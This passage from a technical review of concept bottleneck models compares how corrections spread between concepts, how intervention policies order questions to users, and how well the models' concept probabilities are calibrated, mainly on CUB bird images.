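| Hard | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.909 | 0.923 |
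| Simple percentile | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.839 | 0.910 |
| Empirical percentile | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.901 | 0.923 |
| Confidence region | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.896 | 0.920 |

The hard strategy has the largest area in three of the four columns, although it changes the other concepts the most. The confidence region has the largest area in the fourth, by about 0.001. The confidence region does better on concept accuracy, where it ranks first in both columns with random order.

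Large moves may work better on CUB for the same reason that an autoregressive chain suits it. A few known concepts nearly determine the others, so a large move is usually in the right direction. Both comparisons used only CUB, so they do not show which strategy suits data in which each photograph is labelled separately.

### Learning the update directly

A model can also spread corrections without a joint distribution. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a small network for the purpose. It takes the list of concept scores, with the user's values in place of the corrected ones, and outputs a new score for every concept. A final step puts the user's values back, so the network cannot overwrite them. Training works on a frozen CBM and needs only the usual concept annotations:

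1. Start from the CBM's predicted concepts for a training image.
2. Correct one concept, chosen by a selection policy, using the annotation.
3. Run the updating network and compare its output with all the true concepts, using cross-entropy.
4. Let the policy choose the next concept from the updated scores, and repeat until every concept is correct.

The network learns how often a belly is yellow when the breast is confirmed and the other concepts have their current scores. If that happens 49% of the time in training, an output of 49% gives the lowest loss, so nobody has to choose a logit. But the network does not take the image as input, and it cannot distinguish a confirmed 1 from a prediction of 0.999, so a confident mistake influences the other concepts almost as much as a correction does.

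The table shows how many correction steps a sequentially trained CBM needed to reach four targets, correcting the most uncertain concept first. On CUB, one step corrects one of the 28 concept groups.

| Target | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, concept loss cut to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| CUB, 93.9% label accuracy | about 24 | about 16 |
| AwA2, concept loss cut to a tenth | more than 60 | about 16 |
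| AwA2, 98% label accuracy | 19 | 12 |

The targets are demanding, and correcting 16 of 28 groups is still a lot of work for one photograph. On CUB, the area under the label accuracy curve grew by only about 2%, while the area under the concept loss curve fell by half. On the CelebA faces, which have only eight concepts, the area under the concept loss curve barely changed, from 1.59 to 1.52.

Singhi and colleagues also tried a recurrent network that remembers the whole series of corrections, but it helped little. Starting from the CBM's original scores each time worked slightly better than feeding the network its own previous output. It also has the advantage that the result depends only on which concepts the user has corrected, not on their order. The choice of training policy mattered more. When the simulated user corrected concepts at random, a network trained on random corrections clearly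 beat one trained on the most uncertain concepts.

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the learned update has no matrix a user could inspect. Other methods make the links between concepts explicit. The CREAM model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* has a concept graph that lets a user choose whether a correction changes only the label or also the related concepts. To change the related concepts, the model has to work backwards from the corrected concept to the hidden unit behind it, which requires exactly one such unit per concept.

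*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a hierarchy of concepts. In its example, the model mistakes a locker room for a server room. Correcting "electrical equipment" automatically corrects "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment" below it, and the label changes to "locker room" only after these are corrected too. This inference is sound if the correction removes the general concept, because a room without electrical equipment has no circuit breaker. Adding "electrical equipment" would not justify adding "circuit breaker", since a room with electrical equipment may still lack one.

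### Uncertainty as a gate

The concept predictor of *ReCBM* (August 2026) outputs a probability p and an uncertainty u between 0 and 1 for every concept. Three matrices hold the links between concepts: co-occurrence (A^co), implication (A^imp) and exclusion (A^exc). They start from counts in the training data, compared with what independence would predict, and training then adjusts them. For each concept j, the model adds up the evidence for and against:

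$$E_j^+ = \sum_i s_i\, p_i\,(A^{co}_{ij} + A^{imp}_{ij})$$

$$E_j^- = \sum_i s_i \Big[(1-p_i)(A^{co}_{ij} + A^{imp}_{ij}) + A^{exc}_{ij}\max(p_i + p_j - 1,\, 0)\Big]$$

The ratio E⁺/(E⁺ + E⁻) is the probability that the other concepts suggest for j. The model moves p_j part of the way towards it, and repeats this five or ten times. Three gates control the process:

- The source gate s_i sets how much evidence concept i passes on. It is low if the concept is uncertain or disagrees with its reliable neighbours.
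- The receiver gate sets how far concept j moves. It is high if the concept is uncertain or if well-supported evidence contradicts it.
- The anchor gate mixes the original prediction back in at the end. It is high if the concept is certain and its neighbours offer little evidence.

One of the strongest implications learned on CUB runs from "yellow forehead" to "bill shorter than the head", with a weight of 0.919. The term (1 − p_i)A^imp in the printed formula counts the lack of a yellow forehead as evidence against a short bill, although the implication applies only to birds with yellow foreheads.

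The main experiment corrupted a growing share of the concepts, from none to all. It either replaced them with 0.5 ("missing") or reversed them ("flipped"), and set the uncertainty of every corrupted concept to 1. The table shows accuracy averaged over all shares and over three datasets: CUB, white blood cells and synthetic login records.

| Model | Missing, concepts | Missing, label | Flipped, concepts | Flipped, label |
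|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, joint training | 58.6% | 70.5% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| ProbCBM | 64.7% | 68.8% | 50.1% | 30.1% |
| SCBM | 61.1% | 38.5% | 56.4% | 36.1% |
| ReCBM | 86.6% | 73.7% | 76.0% | 57.6% |

The flipped test is less impressive than it looks. A model that leaves the flipped concepts unchanged must average 50%, because the share of wrong values runs evenly from 0 to 100%. ReCBM is told exactly which values are suspect, and it also trains on wrong values marked the same way. For a yes-or-no concept, knowing that a value is wrong would be enough to correct it. The result shows that the relations can restore concepts once someone has found the errors, but in practice nobody supplies a perfect list of them.

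Ablation tests on CUB with half of the concepts corrupted show what spreading and gating each contribute.

| Version | Missing, concepts | Missing, label | Flipped, concepts | Flipped, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 91.5% | 67.3% | 87.7% | 40.1% |
| Without relations | 58.0% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Without gates | 86.2% | 16.6% | 74.5% | 0.3% |

When concepts are missing, the relations add 33 points of concept accuracy but only one point of label accuracy. Without the gates, the relations still repair many concepts, but they also spread evidence from unreliable ones. Label accuracy then falls from 66.2% to 16.6%, far lower than with no relations at all.

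### When spreading does harm

The yellow-breasted chat, one of CUB's 200 species, has a yellow breast and a white belly. Suppose a photograph of one gives the logits in the running example. The model gives a yellow breast a probability of 27% and a yellow belly 38%, so it predicts that both are absent, which is wrong for the breast and right for the belly. In a standard CBM, correcting the breast makes both concepts right. In the SCBM, the same correction raises the probability of a yellow belly to 83%, so the user has to correct the belly too.

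The harm depends on how clearly the model detects the belly's color. With these covariances, confirming that the breast is yellow changes the belly prediction to yellow if the model had given a yellow belly a probability between about 11% and 50%. If the belly is in plain view and the model gives yellow a probability of 2%, the correction raises it to 14%, and the model still correctly predicts that the belly isn't yellow. A per-input covariance can also reduce the harm by shrinking for birds like the chat.

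The second correction partly offsets the first. If the user marks the breast as yellow and the belly as not yellow, the answers conflict with the learned link between the two concepts, and few logit pairs that match both answers lie inside the confidence region. The breast logit now rises by only about 1.57, and the belly logit falls by about 0.30. The mean logit for a yellow crown, which has a covariance of 0.8 with both, rises by 0.56, compared with 2.06 after the breast correction alone.

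Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that users could edit the covariance matrix, which would let someone who knows chats remove the link. But changing a single entry can make the matrix invalid. If breast, belly and crown each have a variance of 1 and all pairwise covariances are 0.8, setting the covariance between breast and belly to 0 makes the determinant −0.28, and a covariance matrix can't have a negative determinant.

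ReCBM's gates handle an atypical bird poorly for another reason. On CUB, one of the strongest links it learned is between "yellow belly" and "yellow primary colour", with a weight of 0.971. If the user confirms yellow as the chat's primary colour, the white belly conflicts with a reliable neighbour. The receiver gate then opens wider, and the source gate reduces the belly's influence on the other concepts. Only the anchor gate protects a correct but unusual prediction, and it weakens as evidence accumulates. In the printed formula, a concept with no uncertainty keeps half of its original value if the total evidence is 1, and a quarter if it is 3. The update also has no step that keeps a value fixed once the user has set it.

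Average accuracy can hide this harm, because an intervention curve can rise even when corrections turn many other concepts from right to wrong. CUB's per-species labels make the harm even harder to detect.

Spreading a correction to other concepts also spreads the user's mistakes. In the robot experiments of Skirzyński and colleagues, one perfect correction raised a standard CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%, while one expert correction raised it to 89.8% and one correction by a language model to 84.7%. With up to three expert corrections, accuracy was 89.0%, no better than with one. In a standard CBM, a wrong correction changes only its own concept, whereas in an SCBM it would also move every correlated concept in the wrong direction.

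ReCBM lets a user mark a correction as uncertain. To test this, its designers reversed the concepts most likely to push a prediction towards a particular wrong class. On CUB, reversing five concepts produced that class in 80.1% of cases when the corrections were marked as certain and in 29.7% when they were marked as uncertain. On the blood cells, marking five reversed concepts as uncertain hardly helped, and they still produced the wrong class in 84.7% of cases.

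## Choosing which concept to correct, and how many corrections are saved

A user will rarely check all 112 concepts of a bird photograph, so the order of corrections matters. An intervention policy sets that order by scoring every uncorrected concept. The user checks the concept with the highest score, and the policy then scores the rest again.

### Ways to rank concepts

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares six policies for choosing which concept to correct in standard CBMs.

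| Policy | What gives a concept a high score | Runs of the label predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | 1 |
| Uncertainty | A probability close to 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution | A large product of the concept's value and the label's sensitivity to it | 3 |
| Expected change | A large average shift in the label probabilities after the answer | 2K + 2 |
| Expected entropy decrease | A large average drop in the uncertainty about the label | 2K + 2 |
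| Largest error | A large gap between the prediction and the true value | 1 |

The last policy needs the true values, so it only shows how much better a policy could be. The contribution policy multiplies by the concept's value, so a concept that the model wrongly scores near 0 ends up at the bottom of the list.

Concepts also differ in how much work they take to check. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore combine three quantities in a policy called CooP:

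$$\text{score}_k = \alpha \cdot \text{uncertainty}_k + \beta \cdot \text{influence}_k - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}_k$$

CooP's weights α, β and γ are tuned on validation data. For chest x-rays, the cost is set at 1 for concepts that are very easy to label and 10 for very difficult ones. On one bird photograph, a fixed order of corrections started with bill shape and wing colour, which were already visible. CooP instead chose the undertail colour, which was in shadow, and the wing shape, which the closed wings hid.

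The influence term is the difference between the predicted label's current probability and its average probability over the possible answers. As printed, it can be 0 even for a decisive concept. Suppose "present" would raise the label's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, "absent" would lower it to 0.1, and both are equally likely. The average is still 0.5, so the influence is 0. In a hard CBM that averages over every concept combination, the influence is always 0. Averaging the size of the change in probability for each answer would fix this.

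*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* ranks concepts by how much correcting each one would help a chosen target class. This ranking explains a mistake once someone knows the right species, but it cannot help a user who doesn't know the species choose which concept to correct.

### The most uncertain concept and the most useful one

Suppose a model has to choose between a yellow warbler and one other species. Its label predictor picks the warbler if at least two of the belly, crown and throat are yellow, and ignores all other concepts. The bird's primary colour is yellow with probability 60%. If it is, each of the three parts is yellow with probability 90%, otherwise 10%. The bill is black with probability 50%, whatever the other concepts are. These numbers are invented.

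Entropy measures the uncertainty about the label:

$$H(y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

It is 1 bit for an even choice between two species and 0 when one species is certain. The value of asking about concept k is the expected drop in entropy:

$$G_k = H(y \mid x) - \sum_{v \in \{0,1\}} p(c_k = v \mid x)\, H(y \mid x, c_k = v)$$

Once the user has answered some questions, every term also conditions on those answers. In the example, the warbler's probability starts at 59%, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the user says that the primary colour is yellow, the probability rises to 97%, and otherwise it falls to 3%. Either answer leaves 0.18 bits of entropy, so the question reduces entropy by 0.79 bits. The table compares this with a model that has the same concept probabilities but treats the concepts as independent.

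| Concept | Probability | Value if concepts are independent | Value with dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black bill | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Yellow belly (same for crown and throat) | 58% | 0.18 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Yellow primary colour | 60% | 0 bits | 0.79 bits |

The uncertainty policy picks the bill, which gives no information about the species. If the concepts are independent, the best question is about one of the three parts, but if they are dependent, it is about the primary colour. The label predictor doesn't use the primary colour, but knowing it gives the model information about all three parts.

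Shin and colleagues print this criterion with the opposite sign, so anyone who follows the formula literally would start with the least useful concept. The criterion also measures only the benefit of the next question, so two concepts that determine the label only in combination can each have a value of 0. It is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so if the model is confident and wrong, every question appears useless.

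### What a good order saves

On CUB, Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the label error when they chose concepts at random, but only 12 when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first. After 20 corrections, choosing at random had cut the error by less than 4 points, while starting with the most uncertain concepts had cut it by more than 16.

These counts treat each concept as a separate question. If the user corrects a whole group of related concepts at once, such as all wing colours, halving the error takes 11 groups chosen at random or 7 chosen by uncertainty. A group holds four concepts on average, so correcting 7 groups involves more concepts than the 12 corrected singly, but the user answers fewer questions. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of photographs worked better than giving each photograph the same number, because the hard photographs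 then get more of them.

Choosing concepts by the expected drop in entropy did worse than random order on CUB when the label predictor had been trained on predicted concepts, and was competitive only after independent training. On synthetic data it was also worse than random order when every class had a distinctive concept profile, but it was the best practical policy when classes came in groups of ten similar classes. A soft label predictor is one likely cause of such failures. Its output for a concept score of 0.5 need not lie between its outputs for 0 and 1, so the calculated drop can be negative.

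On SkinCon, a set of skin images, the expected-change policy was best, by a smaller margin. Correcting every concept still left an error of about 29%, compared with 0% on CUB. With sequential or joint training, corrections on SkinCon increased the error under every policy. Shin and colleagues suspect that the concept list is too limited and that the corrections remove leaked information.

Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on CUB, chest x-rays and knee x-rays. They report its gain after five questions as 5–10% in the abstract and as 20–25% over any fixed order in the results section. On CUB, choosing questions by uncertainty alone or by influence alone beat the best fixed order, and combining the two beat either one. A policy that used the test labels to pick each question did noticeably better than CooP on all three datasets.

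### The stochastic CBM's intervention curves

All these tests used standard CBMs, in which correcting a concept changes only that concept. Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared the SCBM with a hard CBM, a CEM and an autoregressive CBM, correcting the concept with predicted probability closest to 0.5 at each step. The models had similar label accuracy before any correction, so most of the later differences come from how they respond to corrections.

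| Data | Hard CBM | CEM | Autoregressive CBM | SCBM, shared covariance | SCBM, covariance per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 100 concepts | 58.4% | 58.0% | 59.6% | 58.4% | 59.0% |
| CUB, 112 concepts | 67.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | 69.7% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 71.7% |

On all three datasets, both SCBM versions gained concept accuracy faster than the other models. Their label accuracy also rose faster, most clearly over the first few corrections. The version with a per-input covariance did better on the two image datasets, and the version with a shared covariance did slightly better on the synthetic data. The autoregressive CBM improved faster than the hard CBM. CEM, which was trained here without its usual simulated interventions, responded poorly to corrections.

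The synthetic data suit the SCBM unusually well. Vandenhirtz and colleagues drew the 100 concept logits from a normal distribution with one fixed covariance matrix, as the SCBM assumes. They built the matrix so that ten shared factors account for about 95% of a typical logit's variance, so each corrected concept helps a lot in predicting the others.

On CIFAR-100, both SCBM versions again beat the other models, in three training runs instead of ten.

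When nearly all concepts have been corrected, the SCBM loses its lead, and the autoregressive CBM matches or beats it in label accuracy. Vandenhirtz and colleagues explain that once the user has corrected everything, no concepts remain to update, and the autoregressive CBM benefits from having trained its label predictor on true concepts. They add that an SCBM could also train its two parts independently, although they report no such run. They also argue that nobody would correct that many concepts on a single input.

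When concepts were corrected in random order, accuracy rose more slowly for every model, and the SCBM still did best. On CIFAR-10, the SCBM's first few corrections improved concept accuracy without a matching gain in label accuracy, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute to noise in the CLIP labels.

### Better ordering or better spreading

An SCBM corrected in order of uncertainty benefits both from the order and from spreading each correction to other concepts. Hoffmann and colleagues' results on CUB show the two effects separately. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first, without spreading, raises a standard CBM's label accuracy, averaged over the whole series of corrections, from 89.3% to 95.5%. Spreading corrections made in random order raises it to 90.9% with a shared covariance and 92.3% with one per input. Combining the two gives about 96.6%, so spreading adds only about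 one point for a user who already follows the uncertainty order. Ordering is also easier to adopt, because it needs no new model or training.

The average understates the benefit of spreading because every curve stays close to 100% for most of the series. Singhi and colleagues' learned update likewise barely raised the average on CUB, but it reached a high accuracy target with about a third fewer corrections.

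The gains from spreading corrections to other concepts and from ordering the questions better also can't be separated completely. In a standard CBM, correcting one concept doesn't change the scores of the others, so the uncertainty order is fixed from the start. In an SCBM, confirming a yellow breast can make the model more certain about the belly, which moves the belly down the list and spares the user a redundant question. Part of the apparent gain from spreading therefore comes from better ordering.

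### Users who are unsure or wrong

Nearly all of these experiments replace the user with the dataset's labels, so every answer is right. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested uncertain answers in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, starting with simulated uncertainty in chest x-rays and in sums of handwritten digits. CBMs and CEMs trained on 0/1 concept labels gained much less from corrections when the answers were even slightly uncertain. Training on moderately uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

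They then recruited 89 people through a crowdsourcing site. Each person described two CUB photographs on all 28 concept groups, which gave 4,984 annotations. For every group, such as back colour, participants marked the values they thought possible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. The models had repeatedly misclassified about half of the photographs.

Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, though the many correct zeros they gave to rare values such as "purple" improve the average. They tended to be overconfident, with small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Collins and colleagues judged the answers against the typical annotations for the species, so someone who honestly reported doubt about a bird's hidden back could count as miscalibrated.

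When they fed these answers to CEMs as corrections, the gains were much smaller than with perfect answers. Some answers changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, and others changed a right prediction to a wrong one. Models trained on uncertain labels did better but did not fully close the gap. The participants never saw the model's predictions, so the study measures the quality of human answers, not how people work with a CBM. Chauhan and colleagues ran no experiments with people.

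User errors also affect which concepts are worth checking. A standard CBM gets about 95% of single concepts on CUB right, so if it always accepts the answers of a user who is right 90% of the time, checking concepts at random lowers concept accuracy. Checking concepts with predicted probabilities near 0.5 avoids this, since the model is right on only about half of those.

Hidden parts cause another kind of wrong answer. A common practice is to set every concept of an invisible part to 0, so a black-winged bird whose wing is out of view is marked as not having black wings. When Shin and colleagues applied this rule to CUB photographs on which the model had every concept right, the label error rose to more than seven times its original value.

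Spreading a correction to other concepts makes such mistakes more harmful. In the warbler example, suppose the user wrongly says that the primary colour is not yellow. In the model with independent concepts, the label stays the same because the label predictor does not use that concept. With dependence, the warbler's probability falls from 59% to 3%. In this example, the most valuable question is also the one where a wrong answer does the most damage. If the model were built to treat users as right 90% of the time, the same answer would lower the probability only to 16%. The SCBM does not allow for user error, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave user uncertainty to future work.

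More recent work points the same way:

- *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gave some concepts deliberately wrong values. The paper reports that even a few such errors caused a pronounced loss of accuracy. Noise in the training labels also limited what correct answers could achieve. With every concept corrected, accuracy was 99.8% after clean training, 89.4% with 30% noise and 53.1% with 40%.
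- *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) proposes a CBM whose label depends more strongly on its named concepts than a CEM's does. It gained more than a CEM from correct values and lost more when every value was wrong.
- In a further test of *ReCBM*, marking wrong values as unreliable and right ones as reliable, without changing the values themselves, improved both concepts and labels on three datasets. As in its main experiment, though, the simulated user knew exactly which values were wrong.

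### Few direct comparisons

Most papers compare a new model with the standard CBM and CEM, but seldom with the other new families. Vandenhirtz and colleagues left out ProbCBM because it doesn't model dependence between concepts, so they expected it to respond to corrections like a CEM. None of the papers discussed here compares ProbCBM, the autoregressive CBM, the SCBM and the ECBM on the same series of corrections.

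Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) made the broadest independent comparison in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Using only part of each concept list, they retrained CBM, CEM, ECBM, the autoregressive CBM and the SCBM, and ran corrections on some of them. With 64 of CIFAR-10's 143 concepts, label accuracy before any corrections was 62.3% for the SCBM and 68.9% for the autoregressive CBM, whereas the SCBM had led by almost three points in its own paper. On CUB, the SCBM started at 73.5%, the autoregressive CBM at 75.5% and the standard CBM at 77.6%.

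The standard CBM's error sometimes rose as more concepts were corrected. The autoregressive CBM and the SCBM mostly avoided this. On AwA2, all the corrected models performed almost identically.

The paper's own model, the minimal CBM (MCBM), did best on CIFAR-10 and CUB. Its training pulls each concept's internal value towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A correction inserts one of these two values, so the label predictor receives an input much like those it trained on. The MCBM does not pass corrections on to other concepts, yet it clearly beat both models that do, especially before the user had corrected every concept. Almudévar and colleagues had an interest in that outcome, but it suggests that a label predictor that handles corrected values well can matter more than passing corrections on to other concepts.

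## Whether the stated probabilities are calibrated

A user who checks only the concepts with probabilities between 10% and 90% trusts the model to be nearly always right about the rest. Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured the calibration of the concept probabilities from the stochastic CBM (SCBM) and three competitors. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether modelling concepts jointly gives better probabilities.

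### Two scores for single concepts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability p and the true 0/1 value c. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of concepts that are present, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar c_b\big|$$

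Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and p̄_b and c̄_b are the bin's average probability and average true value. Suppose a model predicts "yellow belly" for eight photographs:

| Probability | Photographs | Yellow bellies | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 0.15 | 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 0.05 | 3 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.76 |

The Brier score is 1.60/8 = 0.20, and the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.10. Lower is better for both.

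The Brier score also penalises predictions that carry little information. The calibration gaps account for 0.0125 of the 0.20, and the other 0.1875 arises because each group contains both yellow and non-yellow bellies. The ECE measures only the gaps. Half of the bellies in these photographs are yellow, so a model that always answered 0.5 would have a perfect ECE of 0 but a worse Brier score of 0.25.

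Pooling concepts can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives "yellow belly" and "black bill" a probability of 0.7 each, and the first is present 60% of the time and the second 80%. The pooled ECE is 0, but each concept's ECE is 0.10. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), which Vandenhirtz and colleagues cite for the metric, defines a marginal calibration error that measures calibration separately for each class.

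### Combinations of concepts

Both scores are computed one concept at a time, so a model can give the right probability for every concept and still be wrong about combinations. For example, on 100 blurred photographs, 50 of furry animals and 50 of scaly ones, the first section's two predictions both give fur and scales a probability of 0.5 each. But the independent model gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, including the two impossible ones, fur with scales and neither.

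| Score | Independent concepts | Concepts that exclude each other |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, one concept at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score, one concept at a time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average gap over the four combinations | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score, summed over the four combinations | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last two rows measure joint calibration by treating each combination as a separate category. *Clinical Prediction Models to Predict the Risk of Multiple Binary Outcomes* (2020) does this for patients who may develop several conditions, using a regression that gives each combination an intercept and a slope. These should be 0 and 1 if the predicted risks are calibrated.

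The CUB bird photographs have 112 concepts, which form far too many combinations to check this way. One alternative is to compare the probability a model gives its predicted combination with how often the whole combination is right. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026), which deals with texts that have many labels, points out that this treats a combination with one wrong label the same as one with many. It also discusses a 2025 method that uses copulas, functions that describe dependence separately from the individual probabilities. The paper that introduced this method tested it on only 20 labels, and estimating copulas for many rare labels is still an open problem. Checking pairs of concepts would be feasible, since 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs.

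A simpler test for a CBM also exists and needs only the ordinary ECE. The evaluator reveals the true value of one concept, lets the model update, and scores its predictions for the others. Once fur is confirmed on the 50 furry animals, the independent model still gives scales a probability of 0.5, although none of them has scales. Its ECE for scales is 0.5, compared with 0 for the other model. Vandenhirtz and colleagues scored single concepts on the models' ordinary predictions, so their calibration results do not measure the dependence that an SCBM adds.

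### The stochastic CBM's results

The table gives their averages over ten training runs, in percent. The uncertainty policy from the previous section uses these same probabilities.

| Data | Score | Hard CBM | CEM | Autoregressive CBM | SCBM, shared covariance | SCBM, covariance per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ECE | 2.44 | 3.25 | 2.73 | 2.33 | 1.85 |
| | Brier | 3.93 | 4.04 | 3.75 | 3.87 | 3.64 |
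| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 4.93 | 7.11 | 6.07 | 2.88 | 2.22 |
| | Brier | 10.42 | 11.06 | 10.70 | 9.95 | 9.84 |
| Synthetic | ECE | 22.38 | 23.55 | 13.54 | 20.10 | 15.57 |
| | Brier | 28.79 | 29.32 | 24.84 | 27.73 | 25.58 |

The SCBM with a per-input covariance has the best scores on both image datasets. Its ECE is lower than the hard CBM's by 0.59 points on CUB and 2.71 on CIFAR-10, several times the variation between training runs. The Brier score improves proportionally less, since much of it reflects how hard the concepts are to predict.

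Even with an ECE of about 2% on CUB, some probabilities can be off by much more than two points. Roughly nine in ten concept values on CUB are "absent", and a model can usually predict those with confidence. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* describes negative predictions as usually well calibrated. If 90% of the predictions had a gap of 0.5 points and the other 10% had a gap of 14 points, the ECE would still be 1.85%.

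Calibration also depends on the reference labels. CUB's concept labels are set per species, so a model that recognises the species and gives "yellow belly" a probability of 99% counts as well calibrated even if the belly is out of frame. The CIFAR-10 concept labels come from a CLIP model, so a calibrated probability there matches how often CLIP would assign the concept.

On the synthetic data, the autoregressive CBM is the best calibrated, although the data come from the kind of normal distribution that the SCBM assumes. All five models do badly there. The hard CBM gets 61% of the concepts right and has an ECE of 22%, so its average confidence is about 84% if overconfidence explains the whole gap. Each synthetic concept is present half of the time, and a model that always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of 25%. Only the autoregressive CBM does better than that, and only slightly. The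 other models predict the concepts better than chance, but their overconfidence worsens their Brier scores by more than their accuracy improves them.

### Spread as a form of recalibration

Better concept probabilities need not come from modelling dependence. The autoregressive CBM models dependence, and its ECE is worse than the hard CBM's on both image datasets. The SCBM differs from both in that it gives each logit a variance, which pulls the average probability towards 0.5. For a logit with mean μ and variance v, a standard approximation is

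$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\eta)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{T}\right), \qquad T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi v}{8}}$$

This has the same form as temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a trained network by dividing every logit by a single number T, chosen on held-out examples. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest method and often the most effective. Networks are commonly overconfident, so the best T is typically above 1, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains.

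In the earlier example, where the logit has mean 2 and standard deviation 3, T is about 2.13, which reproduces the drop in probability from 0.88 to 0.72. If such concepts are in fact present 72% of the time, the spread in the logit removes a calibration gap of 16 percentage points, and would do so even if every covariance between concepts were 0.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues report no temperature-scaled baseline or other recalibration, so it is unclear whether a hard CBM with one fitted temperature would come close to the SCBM's ECE. Testing this would require fitting only one extra number, with no retraining.

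Recalibrating by dividing all logits by the same number would leave concept accuracy unchanged. It would also leave the order of corrections unchanged, because the same logit would still be closest to 0. A lower ECE therefore need not help a user choose which concepts to check.

Adding a variance does not automatically improve calibration, because the network can raise the mean logits to cancel its effect. Training may discourage this in the per-input version. The penalty on the inverse covariance, in the absolute-value form that Marcou and colleagues print, shrinks as the variances of correlated logits grow, so it favours large variances. The shared version was trained without this penalty.

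Comparing the two SCBM versions gives a partial check. On CUB, the version with a shared covariance lowered the ECE only from 2.44% to 2.33%, hardly more than the variation between runs, while the version whose covariance differs between photographs lowered it to 1.85%. On CIFAR-10, the shared covariance gave about three quarters of the improvement that the varying covariance did.

Therefore, neither fixed links between concepts nor a fixed spread did much for calibration on CUB. Temperature scaling might still work there, because it uses held-out images, whereas the SCBM learns its spread from the training images, where the network makes fewer mistakes. The per-input version changes both the spread and the links, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. An SCBM with a per-input variance for each concept and no covariances would separate the two effects.

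Later work on the SCBM does not establish whether its probabilities are calibrated. The post-hoc version of Hoffmann and colleagues would be a good test, since it adds a covariance to frozen mean logits, but their evaluation covers only accuracy and interventions. Marcou and colleagues evaluate concept predictions by the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how a model ranks the images, so halving every logit would change the probabilities but not the area.

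### A second test of ProbCBM's uncertainty

ProbCBM's uncertainty score is a volume in embedding space, so neither the Brier score nor the ECE applies to it. Researchers instead hide part of a photograph and check whether the score rises. Kim and colleagues found that the score rose more often for ProbCBM than for its competitors. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* reports the opposite.

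The paper compared ProbCBM with two standard CBMs, one trained with the usual cross-entropy loss and one with the paper's own loss, concept preference optimisation (CPO). It masked random blocks of three sizes in the CUB training images and measured how the uncertainty of correct concepts changed. Uncertainty rose fairly consistently in both standard CBMs. ProbCBM's uncertainty score hardly changed, and it moved up or down almost at random. The two standard CBMs differed only modestly overall, although with cross-entropy the increases were concentrated in a few concepts.

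The paper uses p(1 − p) as the score for the standard CBMs and the volume for ProbCBM, and rescales both to run from 0 to 1. The volume is sensitive to directions that do not affect the concept's probability, which may explain some of its erratic behaviour. The paper also trained ProbCBM's two parts jointly in its main comparisons, instead of in the original two stages. A random block may miss the bird altogether. So the conflict between the two tests does not show that either is wrong, but together the tests make ProbCBM's score hard to rely on for spotting hidden parts.

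A photograph of a bird with white underparts shows that p(1 − p) is not a reliable measure of uncertainty either. The cross-entropy CBM gave the concept a probability of 1.00. After a block covered the bird, the probability fell to 0.01, reversing the prediction, but the rescaled uncertainty rose only from 0.00 to 0.04. For the CPO model, the probability fell from 0.71 to 0.53 and the uncertainty rose from 0.82 to 1.00.

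The paper cites such examples as evidence that CPO gives better uncertainty estimates. But the CPO model was already very uncertain about the uncovered bird, and its loss makes such uncertainty likely. During training, the model samples a value for each concept and learns only when the sample differs from the annotation. By the paper's formula, the push towards an annotated value with predicted probability p is proportional to (1 − p)², rather than to (1 − p), as with cross-entropy.

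If a concept is present in a share q of similar images, the upward and downward pushes balance when

$$q(1-p)^2 = (1-q)\,p^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

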